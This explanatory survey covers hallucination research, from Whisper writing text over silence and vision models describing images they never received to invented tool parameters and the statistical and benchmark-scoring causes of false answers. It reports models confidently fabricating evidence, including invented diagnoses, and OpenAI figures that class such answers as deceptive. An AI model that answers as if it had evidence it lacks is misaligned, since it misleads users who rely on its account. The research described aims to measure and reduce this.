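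The trade-offs for images do not apply to this error. Unlike a blurred photograph, which has lost information, a recording of an empty room has not lost any speech. Its correct transcript is empty, so the decoder only has to produce the end marker first. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, points out that the training data for models trained on Whisper's own transcripts contains almost no empty transcripts, because speech datasets are usually cut to the parts where someone is talking. In a search for hallucinations, Zolkepli kept 54.7% of clips from AudioSet, a collection of uncut YouTube sound, and 0.41% of clips from GigaSpeech, whose podcasts and YouTube recordings are cut to speech.

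In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) made the first large independent measurement of how often Whisper invents text. They ran 13,140 short recordings through it in April 2023 and again in May. The recordings came from interviews with people who have aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and with a control group. To find invented text, they looked for passages that differed between the two runs and made the transcript longer than the human one, then checked them by hand. They found it in 187 recordings, or 1.4%. In one, a speaker described calling the fire department to rescue a father and a cat, and Whisper added a sentence about a "blood-soaked stroller". Of the 312 transcripts with invented text, 38% contained something harmful, such as violence, made-up names or illnesses, or links to websites. The method missed inventions that were identical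 in both runs, so the true rate was probably higher.

The rate of invented text was 1.7% for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for the control group. Pauses and other stretches without speech made up 41% of the recordings of speakers with aphasia, against 15% for the control group. In a statistical model that included these stretches and the number of words, both were associated with invented text, and the remaining effect of aphasia itself was not significant at the 5% level. The error is therefore more common for people who speak haltingly, including patients whose words end up in clinical notes.

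In December 2023, only 12 of the 187 recordings still resulted in invented text from Whisper. Koenecke and colleagues ran the same recordings through products from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two other companies, found no invented text, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. That comparison favoured the competitors, because the recordings had been selected because Whisper had failed on them, and another model may fail on different ones.

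Later tests on other systems had similar results. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), which is about whispered speech, not OpenAI's Whisper model, reports that four other speech models produced text for 25% to 36% of files containing only noise. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) blanked out 30% of the audio in speech recordings and counted the words each model inserted. Whisper large-v3 inserted 10,365, two sizes of the Granite model inserted 7,689 and 10,187, and the Canary model inserted 4,552. Whisper small inserted 51,797, mostly by repeating phrases in a loop.

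For recordings with no speech, the rates are far above 1%. Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, ran large-v3 on 301,317 files of noise, silence and everyday sounds, and it wrote words for 40.3% of them. "Thank you" made up about a quarter of the hallucinations and "thanks for watching" a tenth, which suggests that Whisper learned them from video subtitles. In a smaller set, the rate was 52% for one-second clips, 12% for ten-second clips and 62% for thirty-second clips. Zolkepli measured 61.9% on 42 clips of background noise from quiet rooms and 89.9% on 1,168 clips of other sounds, so a rate for Whisper means little unless the clips and settings are reported with it.

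Some remedies work without changing the model. Barański and colleagues surrounded clear speech with other sounds and measured the word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words spoken. Whisper's rate was 105%, which is possible because there is no limit to how many words it can add. Removing the stretches without speech beforehand, using a separate program called a voice activity detector, reduced the rate to 8.0%. Deleting repetitions and a list of common invented phrases from the transcript reduced it to 17.1%, and doing both reduced it to 6.5%. They also report detecting no hallucinations after the deletion, but they used the same list to detect them, so the count would be zero even if other invented text remained.

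Other remedies change the model or its internal signals. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports over 80% fewer cases of invented text on sounds without speech, with no loss of accuracy on speech. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) found patterns in the encoder's output that accompany invented text. Shifting the output away from them cut the rate of invented text for large-v3 from 86.9% to 27.3%, but slightly reduced accuracy on speech.

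Training that discourages a model from writing words over silence can also make it leave out real speech. Zolkepli tested a version of Whisper that the company Mesolitica had retrained for Malay, using data that included sounds without speech. It wrote words over silence much less often, but it also missed many spoken phrases. Zolkepli's remedy adds synthetic recordings of the phrases Whisper tends to invent, such as "thank you for watching", so that the model learns to write them down when they are spoken and leave them out when they are not. Across 33 pairs of retrained models that differed only in these recordings, including them reduced invented words in 31 pairs and improved the recovery of spoken phrases in 32.

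| | Whisper large-v3 | Mesolitica's Malay version | Zolkepli's best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent clips with words written | 61.9% | 16.7% | 2.4% |
| Spoken phrases recovered | 69.8% | 41.1% | 82.7% |
| Word error rate, English | 3.5% | 10.6% | 4.1% |
| Character error rate, average of 58 languages | 30.5% | 168.1% | 39.8% |

The 2.4% is one clip out of 42. On 4,421 real recordings without speech, most of them chosen because large-v3 had written words over them, the best model still wrote words over 47.8%. The spoken phrases in the test are synthetic, like those in training, so part of the improvement may come from training on artificial voices. Zolkepli also sets 4.0% as the highest acceptable English word error rate for a released model, which the best model exceeds at 4.1%.

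## How models answer about evidence they were never given

Chatbots that accept images and documents can answer questions about a file that never reached them, whereas Whisper at least has a recording to work from when it writes "thank you" over silence. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "mirage" for an answer that describes an image the model did not receive, without expressing doubt or mentioning that the image is missing. The paper distinguishes this from hallucination, in which a model invents details about something that is there. A mirage can be correct. For example, a model asked the color of the animal's stripes in a missing photograph of a zebra would be right to answer "black and white".

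### Questions about absent images

To measure how often this happens, Asadi and colleagues wrote Phantom-0, a set of 200 questions that each refer to an image. The questions cover 20 categories, from chest X-rays to licence plates, with ten questions in each. They sent the questions to current models without attaching any images. The models, which included OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time on average.

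The models described the missing images in specific detail, and different models contradicted each other. Asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 named kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 named heart muscle, and each listed cell structures as evidence. Gemini 3 Pro read out a Texas licence plate and reported exactly 98 people in a crowd. Asked to interpret a chest X-ray, GPT-5 wrote a report in the standard format that found nothing wrong, which might reassure a patient who was ill.

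GPT-5 also judged the responses, counting each one as a mirage unless it mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty. A refusal for some other reason would count as a mirage, so the rates may be somewhat too high.

Small changes to the prompt had a large effect on how often models produced mirages. When Asadi and colleagues added an instruction to base every statement on the visual evidence, most models produced them 90% to 100% of the time. Engineers commonly use such instructions because they improve accuracy when there is an image. The models acknowledged missing images more often in the companies' own chat applications than when a program called them directly, but the mirage rate in the applications rose again when the question included a line saying there was one attachment. A program that adds this line automatically could therefore make mirages more likely when an upload fails.

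The researchers used the same line in a medical test, telling Gemini 3 Pro that one image was attached when none was, and asking it to describe the image and give a final diagnosis. They repeated this 200 times for each of five kinds of image: skin moles, heart tracings, brain scans, chest X-rays and tissue slides. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common results, but diseases were more common in total, and included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. The test covers only one model, and its prompt both claimed that an image existed and demanded a diagnosis. It shows what kind of diagnosis this model tends to invent, but not how often a patient whose upload failed would receive one.

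*Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) removed the images from scientific questions and put the questions to 28 models, collecting 31,248 responses. Only 9.2% of the responses explicitly identified the missing information. Not all of the rest are mirages, because the prompt asked for an answer and the question text sometimes contained useful clues. Removing the images lowered every model's accuracy, by 14.5 percentage points on average.

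### How much of a test score depends on the image

Those clues also affect the tests that companies use to show that their models understand images. Asadi and colleagues ran four models on six such tests, with and without the images. Without the images, the models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on average, and between 60% and 99% on individual tests.

Some of the accuracy that models keep without images is luck. On yes-or-no questions, random guessing is right half the time, which is 62.5% of the accuracy of a model that scores 80%. On MMMU-Pro, a test of university subjects with four options per question, GPT-5.1 answered 48% of questions correctly without images and 76% with them, so it kept 63% of its accuracy. After subtracting the 25 points expected by chance from both scores, it kept 23 points out of 51, or 45%, which is still a lot for a test of visual understanding.

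Asadi and colleagues also state that, for every model on every test, accuracy without images was larger than the gain from adding them. Counts elsewhere in their paper do not fit this claim. Gemini 3 Pro answered 32% of microscopy questions correctly without the images (335 of 1,042) and 69% with them, so the gain of 37 points was larger than its score without images. On a set of medical questions, it scored 38% without images and 78% with them, a gain of 40 points.

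To test how well a model could answer from text alone, the researchers trained a small language model that cannot process images. It has 3 billion parameters, while some of the leading models have hundreds of billions. They trained it on 100,000 multiple-choice questions from ReXVQA, a large set of questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On test questions it had not seen, the model scored higher than all the leading models in the comparison and more than 10% higher than radiologists on average.

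The model had learned patterns in how the questions were worded. For example, if the correct option tends to be worded more cautiously than the wrong ones, a model can learn to pick the cautious one. Li and colleagues studied this kind of shortcut in hair colour and hospital images. A high score on this test is therefore poor evidence that a model can read X-rays. The result also doesn't show that a text model can do a radiologist's job, because the radiologists had not practised on 100,000 questions from the same source.

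One way to clean up a test is to remove every question that a model can answer without the image. Asadi and colleagues removed any question that at least one of three models got right without it, which left 23% to 26% of the questions in three tests. On the remaining medical questions, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 65.5% to 41.1%. But models can also get questions right by guessing. If three models guess independently among five options, at least one will be right 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, of the time. The method therefore removes many questions that do require the image, and Asadi and colleagues recommend the cleaned tests only for comparing the models used in the cleaning.

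Test designers often look for questions that don't need the image by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with simply leaving the image out. When told to guess, GPT-5.1 did worse in 23 of the 30 subjects in MMMU-Pro, better in five and equally well in two. They suggest that the model works differently in the two cases, and draws on hidden patterns in the questions only when it proceeds as if there were an image. The comparison covers one model, and the instruction to guess also asked for a reason, which may have affected the answers. Either way, designers who rely on guessing will probably miss some of these questions.

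### Why training leaves room for mirages

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace mirages to how training scores answers. A model that answers questions about images learns p(a|q,v), the probability of answer a given question q and image v. The penalty on each training example, called the loss, is log₂(1/p), where p is the probability the model gave to the correct answer. The loss is zero when p is 1 and grows as p falls.

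Suppose that the question "Is this bone broken?" always comes with a clear X-ray, and that the correct answer is "yes" 90% of the time. A model that reads every X-ray perfectly has a loss of zero. A model that ignores the X-rays does best by always giving "yes" a probability of 0.9. Its loss is 0.15 for each broken bone and 3.32 for each intact one, which averages out to

0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32 ≈ 0.47 bits

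If the correct answer were "yes" 99% of the time, ignoring the X-rays would cost only 0.08 bits. The general formula for this cost is

I(A;V|Q) = H(A|Q) − H(A|Q,V)

H(A|Q), the entropy of the answer given the question, measures how uncertain the answer is to someone who knows only the question. It is also the lowest average loss any model can reach without the image. H(A|Q,V) is the same quantity for someone who also has the image. The difference between the two, known as the conditional mutual information, is the information the image adds. When the question alone mostly determines the answer, this difference is small, and training only slightly favors a model that uses the image.

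Ahmed and colleagues go further and write that more training data of the same kind cannot separate the two models. This is strictly true only if the image adds no information, because otherwise the model that uses it has a lower loss. Adding the image raised accuracy by between 1 and 77 percentage points across the ten kinds of images they used, which included X-rays, documents and video frames.

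Even a model that reads every image well can produce mirages, because ordinary training data contain no questions with a missing or unrelated image. The loss therefore does not depend at all on what the model does in those cases. Ahmed and colleagues suppose that it fills the gap by averaging over the images that usually accompany the question:

p(a | q, no image) = ∫ p(a | q, v) p(v | q) dv

Here p(v|q) is the probability of image v given question q, according to the training data. The integral averages the model's answers over all possible images, weighted by these probabilities.

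For example, suppose that 70% of the images that come with the question "What is this mole?" show a melanoma and 30% show a harmless mole. The model answers "melanoma" with probability 0.9 for the first kind and 0.1 for the second. Without an image, the probability of "melanoma" is

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66

If the training images instead came from a clinic where 5% of photographed moles are melanomas, the same calculation would give 0.14. Collections of medical images contain many diseases because people tend to save and publish noteworthy cases. This could explain why Gemini 3 Pro invented so many diseases, but its training text could have had the same effect, since medical writing also focuses on disease.

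A generative spam filter uses the same sum to handle a message with an unreadable link. But a chatbot samples one answer instead of reporting the 0.66. About two times in three, that answer is "melanoma", in the same words it would use for a real photograph.

The averaging is an assumption, because the training loss does not constrain the model's behaviour when there is no image. Ahmed and colleagues also simplify the formula by replacing the average with the answer for the most likely image. In the example, this would give 0.9 instead of 0.66, so the simplification works well only when one kind of image is much more common than the rest.

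### Training a model to decline

The most direct remedy is to add the missing cases to the training data. Ahmed and colleagues do this in TIDE, a two-stage method. The first stage trains the link between the image network and the language model to match each question with its own image rather than with four others. The second shows the model each question four times: with the correct image, a blank image, a wrong image of the same kind (such as another patient's chest X-ray) and a wrong image of a different kind. The model learns to answer when the image is correct and to decline in the other three cases.

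They applied the method to ten models with downloadable weights, some several times with different random starting points, for 15 training runs in total. They then tested each one on 1,000 new questions. The models produced mirages for 45.0% to 88.2% of the blank and wrong images before training, and for 2.9% to 18.1% afterwards.

The second stage seems to do most of the work. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model they studied most closely, the first stage alone raised the mirage rate from 45.0% to 72.6%. They also trained copies of this model using only the second stage and different selections of examples:

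| Training examples | Mirages, blank image | Mirages, wrong image of same kind | Mirages, wrong image of different kind | Declined although image was correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (original model) | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% | 1.6% |
| correct images only | 100% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 0% |
| correct and blank images | 0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 0% |
| correct images, plus unanswerable questions about them | 91.2% | 72.0% | 68.8% | 0.4% |
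| all four kinds | 0% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 22.2% |

In the second row, training on correct images alone raised accuracy on valid questions from 49.0% to 56.2%. An engineer who adapted a model to their own images this way and measured only accuracy would see an improvement. But the resulting model never flagged a blank image. General practice at declining (fourth row) did not help either, because the model needed training examples in which the image itself was the problem.

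Wrong images of the same kind remain the hardest case. Over four runs of the full method on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the average mirage rate fell from 73.9% to 0.4% for blank images, but only from 37.5% to 24.4% for wrong images of the same kind. A blank image is easy to recognise without reading the question, while another patient's chest X-ray looks like the right image for a question about a chest X-ray. A mix-up between two patients in a hospital would produce this kind of error.

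The method also makes models decline when they should answer, which Ahmed and colleagues call false abstention. The four runs declined on about 14.8% of correct images on average, compared with 2.6% for the original model. The runs differed only in their random starting point, yet the rate ranged from 3.5% to 25.0%. For another model, one run reached 44.3%. An adjustment after training can lower the rate, but it also brings back some mirages.

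Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often images go missing. Suppose a service receives 1,000 questions, each with an image, and 10 of the images arrive blank. At the average rates above, training would prevent about seven mirages and cause about 121 more refusals of good images. That may be acceptable for medical scans, but it would not be worthwhile for holiday photographs. Filters that check an answer before releasing it involve a similar trade-off.

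The mirage rates are probably too high. GPT-5.5 judged the responses using written captions of the images, and when human annotators checked a sample from the development questions, they agreed with only about 60% of its mirage verdicts. The five models and settings in that sample kept the same order under the annotators' verdicts, so the improvement is more certain than its exact size. On a separate public set of questions, the method reduced the mirage rate from 38.0% to 5.2% with almost no change in accuracy.

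### OpenAI's missing-image test

Some companies already train models on cases where evidence is missing. When OpenAI announced GPT-5 in August 2025, it described a test that removed all the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts in scientific papers. Its earlier model o3 still gave confident answers 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. The system card, OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5, reports these results as rates of deception, which it defines as responses that misrepresent the model's reasoning or actions.

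According to the system card, OpenAI trained GPT-5 on requests with important content removed and rewarded the model for admitting it could not complete the task. The argument that training never covers missing images therefore does not fully apply to GPT-5. But GPT-5 was among the models that described missing images in the Phantom-0 test. The two tests use different questions and settings, so a low rate on one does not guarantee a low rate on the other.

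The improvement did not carry over to the next models. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published in December, compares GPT-5.1 Thinking with GPT-5.2 Thinking:

| Share of responses OpenAI classed as deceptive | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Missing image, strict output format | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Missing image, lenient output format | 34.1% | 54.0% |
| Browsing tool that returns errors | 9.4% | 9.1% |
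| Ordinary use | 7.7% | 1.6% |

OpenAI attributes part of the increase to prompts with strict requirements, such as an instruction to output only an integer. A model that follows this instruction cannot report that the image is missing. This explains much of the 88.8%, but the rate also rose by 20 points under the lenient format, and strict formats had made almost no difference to GPT-5.1. Ahmed and colleagues found a similar effect when they told Qwen2.5-VL-7B to answer directly, which raised its mirage rate from 44.7% to 89.9%. After the model had gone through the full training method, the same instruction raised the rate only from 13.9% to 15.6%.

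The results in the last row of the table moved in the opposite direction, so a model can become more reliable in everyday use while getting worse at noticing a missing image. A company that processes thousands of scanned charts would learn little from the 1.6% figure. It would do better to leave out some images on purpose and count how often the model answers anyway. Software that accepts only a number also needs to accept a value that means "no image received".

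### Missing documents

The same thing can happen with text. *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received*, an essay published by Hetzscholdt (2026) and credited to Anthropic's model Claude, lists several ways a document can get lost. A scanned PDF may contain page images but no text, a link may lead to a login page, or a program may cut off a long file at a token limit. The user still receives a tidy summary based on the request, the file name and what such documents usually contain.

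The essay's main figure for how often models answer about evidence they were never given is OpenAI's 86.7%. That rate comes from a test with images, and it would be a mistake to apply it to documents. Ahmed and colleagues' reasoning also applies if v stands for a document, since a model that has only learned to summarise real reports has no example of what to do with an empty one. But language models' training text includes many messages in which someone points out a forgotten attachment, so it may contain more examples of missing documents than of missing images.

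An empty file is also easier to catch than a wrong one. The program that extracts the text can count the characters and, if there are none, stop before the model writes anything. It can also tell the user that it gave the model only the first 20 of 60 pages. But it can't detect by counting that someone has uploaded the wrong contract, a mistake like uploading another patient's X-ray.

### Missing values in tool calls

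Language models can also operate other software through tool calls, which are structured requests that a program carries out, such as a search or a hotel booking. Each tool has parameters to fill in. For a hotel booking, these might be the city, the dates and the number of guests. If the user has not mentioned the number of guests, a model can ask, or it can write "2" because most bookings are for two people.

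*SilentProbe* (2026) tested models on real online services, using a tool with 20 parameters. One was a pagination cursor, a code that the service supplies with one page of results so that the user can request the next. The models could not know this code in advance, but two of them filled it in on every call (58 of 58 and 67 of 67), while five others did so in none of 72 calls. On average, the models filled in 5.4 parameters per call, although the task needed only three. When the researchers removed the 17 irrelevant parameters from the tool, the average fell to exactly three.

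The large difference between models suggests that training can instil or remove the tendency to invent values. Based on the last result, engineers can also take the simple precaution of leaving out any field the task doesn't need, but this doesn't help when the task requires the missing value.

A model can sometimes correctly infer a value that the user leaves out. If someone asks for a table "tomorrow", a model that knows today's date can work out the right one. *UniACE* (2026), a framework for testing such systems, instructs judges to accept a correct inference from context or a question to the user, but to give a score of zero to any call with an invented value. Judges could disagree about some cases, since a model might settle on two guests because an earlier message mentioned an anniversary, which could count as either an inference or an invention.

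Tools can also fail to return information. In OpenAI's tests with a browsing tool that did not work, o3 gave deceptive answers 61% of the time and GPT-5 11%. OpenAI had also trained GPT-5 on tasks with disabled tools. Unlike in the missing-image test, the improvement lasted in later models, whose rates were 9.4% and 9.1%. This may be because a broken tool usually returns an error message, while nothing in the input shows that an image is missing.

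*System 1 agents* (2026) gives the model less to compose. The program collects the text values a tool call might need and presents them as options, so the model's task is closer to choosing a label than to writing. If a required value is missing or uncertain, the program shows the user a fixed message with the parameter's name and the start of its description, then uses the reply. The test set includes 174 requests that lack a required value and 1,645 complete ones. This design suits bookings and database searches, where most values appear in the request itself. It is less useful for sending emails, because the main value is the message, which has not been written yet.

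## Why plausible outputs include false ones

A language model can invent an answer even when the request is complete. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai's birthday is in the autumn. All three answers are plausible because a wrong date has the same form as the right one.

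Kalai and colleagues, from OpenAI and the Georgia Institute of Technology, revised their explanation in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026). Pretraining, the first stage of training, fits a model to a very large collection of text. They argue that a good fit produces some false statements even if every sentence in the collection is true. Later training could teach the model to decline to answer, but the tests that companies use to compare models reward guessing.

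### Recognising true statements and generating them

Suppose that a collection of text consists only of true statements of the form "X was born on D", and that it mentions 1,000 people equally often. With 365 possible dates for each person, there are 365,000 possible statements, of which 1,000 are true. A model has learned the birthdays of 800 people and gives each of those true statements its correct probability, 0.001. For the other 200 people, it has learned how often the text mentions them but not their birthdays, so it spreads the remaining 0.2 of probability evenly over their 73,000 possible statements. Only one in 365 of those is true, so a statement drawn from the model is false 19.9% of the time.

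The same model can serve as a classifier because it assigns a probability to every statement. Kalai and colleagues call the classifier's task "Is-It-Valid". The classifier labels a statement valid if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of false statements, and invalid otherwise. In the example, the cut-off is 1/364,000. The 800 learned birthdays have probabilities far above it. The 73,000 statements about the other people each have a probability of 1/365,000, just below the cut-off, so the classifier labels them all invalid, including the 200 that are true.

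The test for this classifier is half true statements, drawn as often as they occur in the text, and half false ones, drawn evenly from all the false ones. The program gets every false statement right and a fifth of the true ones wrong, so its error rate is 0.10. Kalai and colleagues proved that the error rates of the generator and the classifier are linked:

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that an output drawn from the model is false.
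- err_iiv is the classifier's error rate on the half-and-half test.
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid outputs divided by the number of false ones, here 1,000/364,000, or about 0.003.
- δ is the gap between two shares: the share of the training text that lies above the cut-off, and the share of the model's own output that does.

In the example both shares are 80%, so δ is zero and the bound is 19.7%, just under the true rate of 19.9%. Now suppose that the model shifts 2 percentage points of probability from the 200 unknown people to the 800 known ones. Then δ is 0.02, and

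err ≥ 2 × 0.10 − 0.003 − 0.02 = 0.177

At least 17.7% of outputs must be false. The actual rate is 18.0%.

The proof treats the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately. A false statement above the cut-off adds 1/(2|E|) to the classifier's error rate, but more than twice as much, over 1/|E|, to the generator's. For true statements below the cut-off, the proof compares total probabilities. If 20% of the training text lies there, then 20% of the model's output does too, give or take δ. True statements can make up very little of that output, because there are only |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the rest must be false statements.

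A model can avoid the bound only by making δ large, but pretraining tends to make δ small. The training loss is the logarithm of 1/p for each piece of text, as in the X-ray example. If δ is not zero, multiplying every probability above the cut-off by one common factor, then rescaling, would lower the loss. A model flexible enough to make that adjustment should therefore end up with a small δ. A model that never mentioned the 200 unknown people would make no false statements, but its loss would be infinite as soon as one of their birthdays appeared in the text.

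Real models seem to behave this way before later training. Kalai and colleagues reprint a chart from OpenAI's GPT-4 report in which the pretrained model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions but became less so after reinforcement learning. The chart measures a property related to δ rather than δ directly.

The classifier in the theorem is the language model with a cut-off applied, so the theorem relates two properties of one model rather than predicting its error rate from a separate test. It guarantees nothing when classification is easy. For example, if err_iiv is 0.01 and the other terms are unchanged, the bound is below zero. The theorem is useful because statisticians have studied for decades what makes classification hard, and the same causes apply to generation. Current models rarely misspell words because correct spelling follows patterns they can learn, while birthdays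 follow no pattern.

### Facts that appear only once

For facts without a pattern, the error rate depends on how often each fact appears in the training text. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, derived the first bound of this kind from an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. A mention of someone's birthday is new to the rest of a large collection exactly when no other sentence gives that person's birthday. The share of mentions that appear only once is therefore a good estimate of the chance that the next mention will be about somebody new.

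If 20% of the birthday mentions in a collection of text are the only mention of that person's birthday, about 20% of further mentions would be about people whose birthdays the collection does not include. A model that matches the distribution of the text makes about 20% of its birthday statements about such people. It has no information about their birthdays, so nearly all of those statements are false.

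Kalai and Vempala left out questions and refusals. Their example was a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich for lunch at a particular place last Tuesday. Almost any invented sentence like that is false, and if half of such posts appear once in the training text, a model that matches the text should get about half of them wrong. The later papers add questions and allow "I don't know" as a valid answer. With N training examples and a share sr of them seen once, the bound is

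err ≥ sr − 2/|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, 364 for birthdays. The 2 counts the valid answers, which are the right date and "I don't know". The bound holds with a probability of at least 99%. With sr at 20%, 100 million mentions and δ at zero, it comes to 18.0%. Kalai and colleagues also describe a learning method that, at those values, errs at most 20.1% of the time, so the bound is close to the best possible. With only 10,000 mentions the third term is about 0.9, and the formula guarantees nothing.

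The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, treats birthdays missing from the training text as if they were chosen after training. It can do this because training cannot depend on dates that the text does not contain. The classifier's answers are fixed by then, and its expected error rate on these questions is one half. The factor of 2 in the main theorem turns that half into nearly the whole share of unseen facts.

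Adding "I don't know" replies to the training text does not solve the problem. A model that matches the text gives that reply as often as people did, but people wrote it when they themselves didn't know the answer. If 10% of replies to birthday questions are "I don't know", then when the model is asked about someone whose birthday it has never seen, it says "I don't know" 10% of the time and makes up a date the other 90%.

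The bound assumes that the answers are random and unrelated to one another, that each fact has a single wording, and that users ask about the same things in the same proportions as the training text. The 20% is therefore an average across questions. A model is almost always right about Einstein's birthday and, unless it declines to answer, almost always wrong about the birthday of someone who does not appear in its training text.

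### Errors about facts that appear often

False references were among the first hallucinations to become notorious, but the seen-once explanation does not fit them. Titles of books and articles appear on publishers' pages, in CVs and in other people's references, so few of them should occur only once. Kalai and Vempala conclude that these errors are not statistically necessary. A plain database built from the same text would avoid them. The cause may be how a network stores titles, and this might also explain why models invent software packages when they write code.

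Kalai and colleagues treat such cases as poor models: the pattern exists, but the model cannot represent it or has not learned it. For questions with C possible answers of which exactly one is right, and with no option to decline, they proved that

err ≥ 2(1 − 1/C)·opt

where opt is the lowest error rate that any classifier made from that type of model can reach. Their example is a trigram model, a type common in the 1980s and 1990s that predicts each word from the previous two. It has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind" or "his mind". The last two words are the same in both sentences, so the model cannot distinguish them. Its opt is ½, C is 2, and it must be wrong at least half the time, however much text it trains on.

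Language models have a similar weakness with letters. DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts at counting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which contains one. It receives text as tokens such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", not as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to write out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and reached the right answer. Neither spelling words out nor adding data about birthdays would fix both letter-counting and birthday errors.

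Models also make errors when their training text contains false statements, when a question is unlike any in that text, and when no computer could solve the problem in a reasonable time, such as breaking a strong cipher.

### Why guessing survives later training

After pretraining, companies train their models further on examples, ratings and rewards, which reduces false answers. This stage doesn't require the model to match the training text, so the bounds above no longer apply. Kalai and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to how developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a random guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average. Under this scoring, declining never gives a higher expected score than guessing, however low the model's confidence.

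"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten influential tests and finds that nine give no credit for declining to answer. The tenth, WildBench, can give some, but under its scoring guide an honest "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer with invented details.

OpenAI's web page *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. GPT-5-mini declined to answer 52% of the questions, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. The older o4-mini declined 1%, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong. Ranking the models by accuracy puts o4-mini ahead by two percentage points, although it gave nearly three times as many false answers.

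The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to charge for errors and to state the charge in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold that the test designer chooses. If a model's answer is right with probability q, its expected score is

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when q is greater than t, so the model should answer only when its confidence exceeds the threshold. For an answer that is 80% likely to be right, the rule works out as follows:

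| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score at 80% confidence | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.80 | answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.60 | answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.20 | answer |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1.00 | decline |

Exams such as India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT have already used penalties for wrong answers. The new part is telling the model what the penalty is. A model that knows the penalty can guess freely when there is none and hold back when it is high. If the penalty is hidden, a cautious model does well on some tests and badly on others without being able to tell why. Kalai and colleagues want developers to add stated penalties to the main tests, because a separate hallucination test has little effect when the other tests reward guessing.

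The rule depends on the model having a usable estimate of its own confidence, and it does not prevent errors made with full confidence. It also treats all errors as equally bad, though a wrong acronym matters less than a wrong weight limit for a lift. Chatbot users also rarely state a threshold.

The claim that scoring causes hallucination to persist is an inference, because Kalai and colleagues did not train models under different scoring rules and compare them. GPT-5-mini's 52% abstention rate also shows that a company can release a model that often declines to answer, even though the usual tests penalize this. Scoring is probably one influence among several.

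### Error rates with refusals counted

Kalai and colleagues ran SimpleQA on four leading models released in 2025, using default settings. They then added a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice, another call to the same model checks whether the answers agree, and the program declines to answer if they do not. They published each model's average score with no penalty for errors and with a penalty of one point per error. The difference between the two scores is the share of wrong answers, and the share left after counting correct and wrong answers is the share declined. Rounding may shift the wrong and declined shares by about a point.

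| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right, with safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard | Declined, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% | 46% |

Claude Opus 4.5 ranks last on accuracy. When each error loses a point, it ranks second, narrowly ahead of GPT-5 and Grok 4, because it declined a third of the questions. But when it did answer, it was wrong 45% of the time, about as often as those two. Gemini 3 Pro got 28% of its answers wrong.

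These rates are high because the questions are hard. One asks for the years in which the Mexican general Santa Anna was vice president. The rates are a poor guide to how often the models err on everyday requests, and newer models may do better or worse. The researchers also did not equalise how much computation each model used, so the table is not a fair ranking.

Stating the penalty in the question changed the models' behaviour. With one point off per error, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 once the question mentioned the penalty, and Grok 4's rose from 0.02 to 0.22. But with a stated penalty of three or nine points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard. They were too confident, since they would have scored higher by declining every question.

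The safeguard lowered accuracy in all four models under ordinary scoring, which gives companies a reason not to adopt it. When the instructions stated a penalty for errors, it raised every score. Kalai and colleagues also report a gain of one or two points when the instructions said errors were free. In that test, however, they had changed the safeguard to pick the better of two answers and never decline, so the gain is evidence for a different method.

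### Validity against breadth

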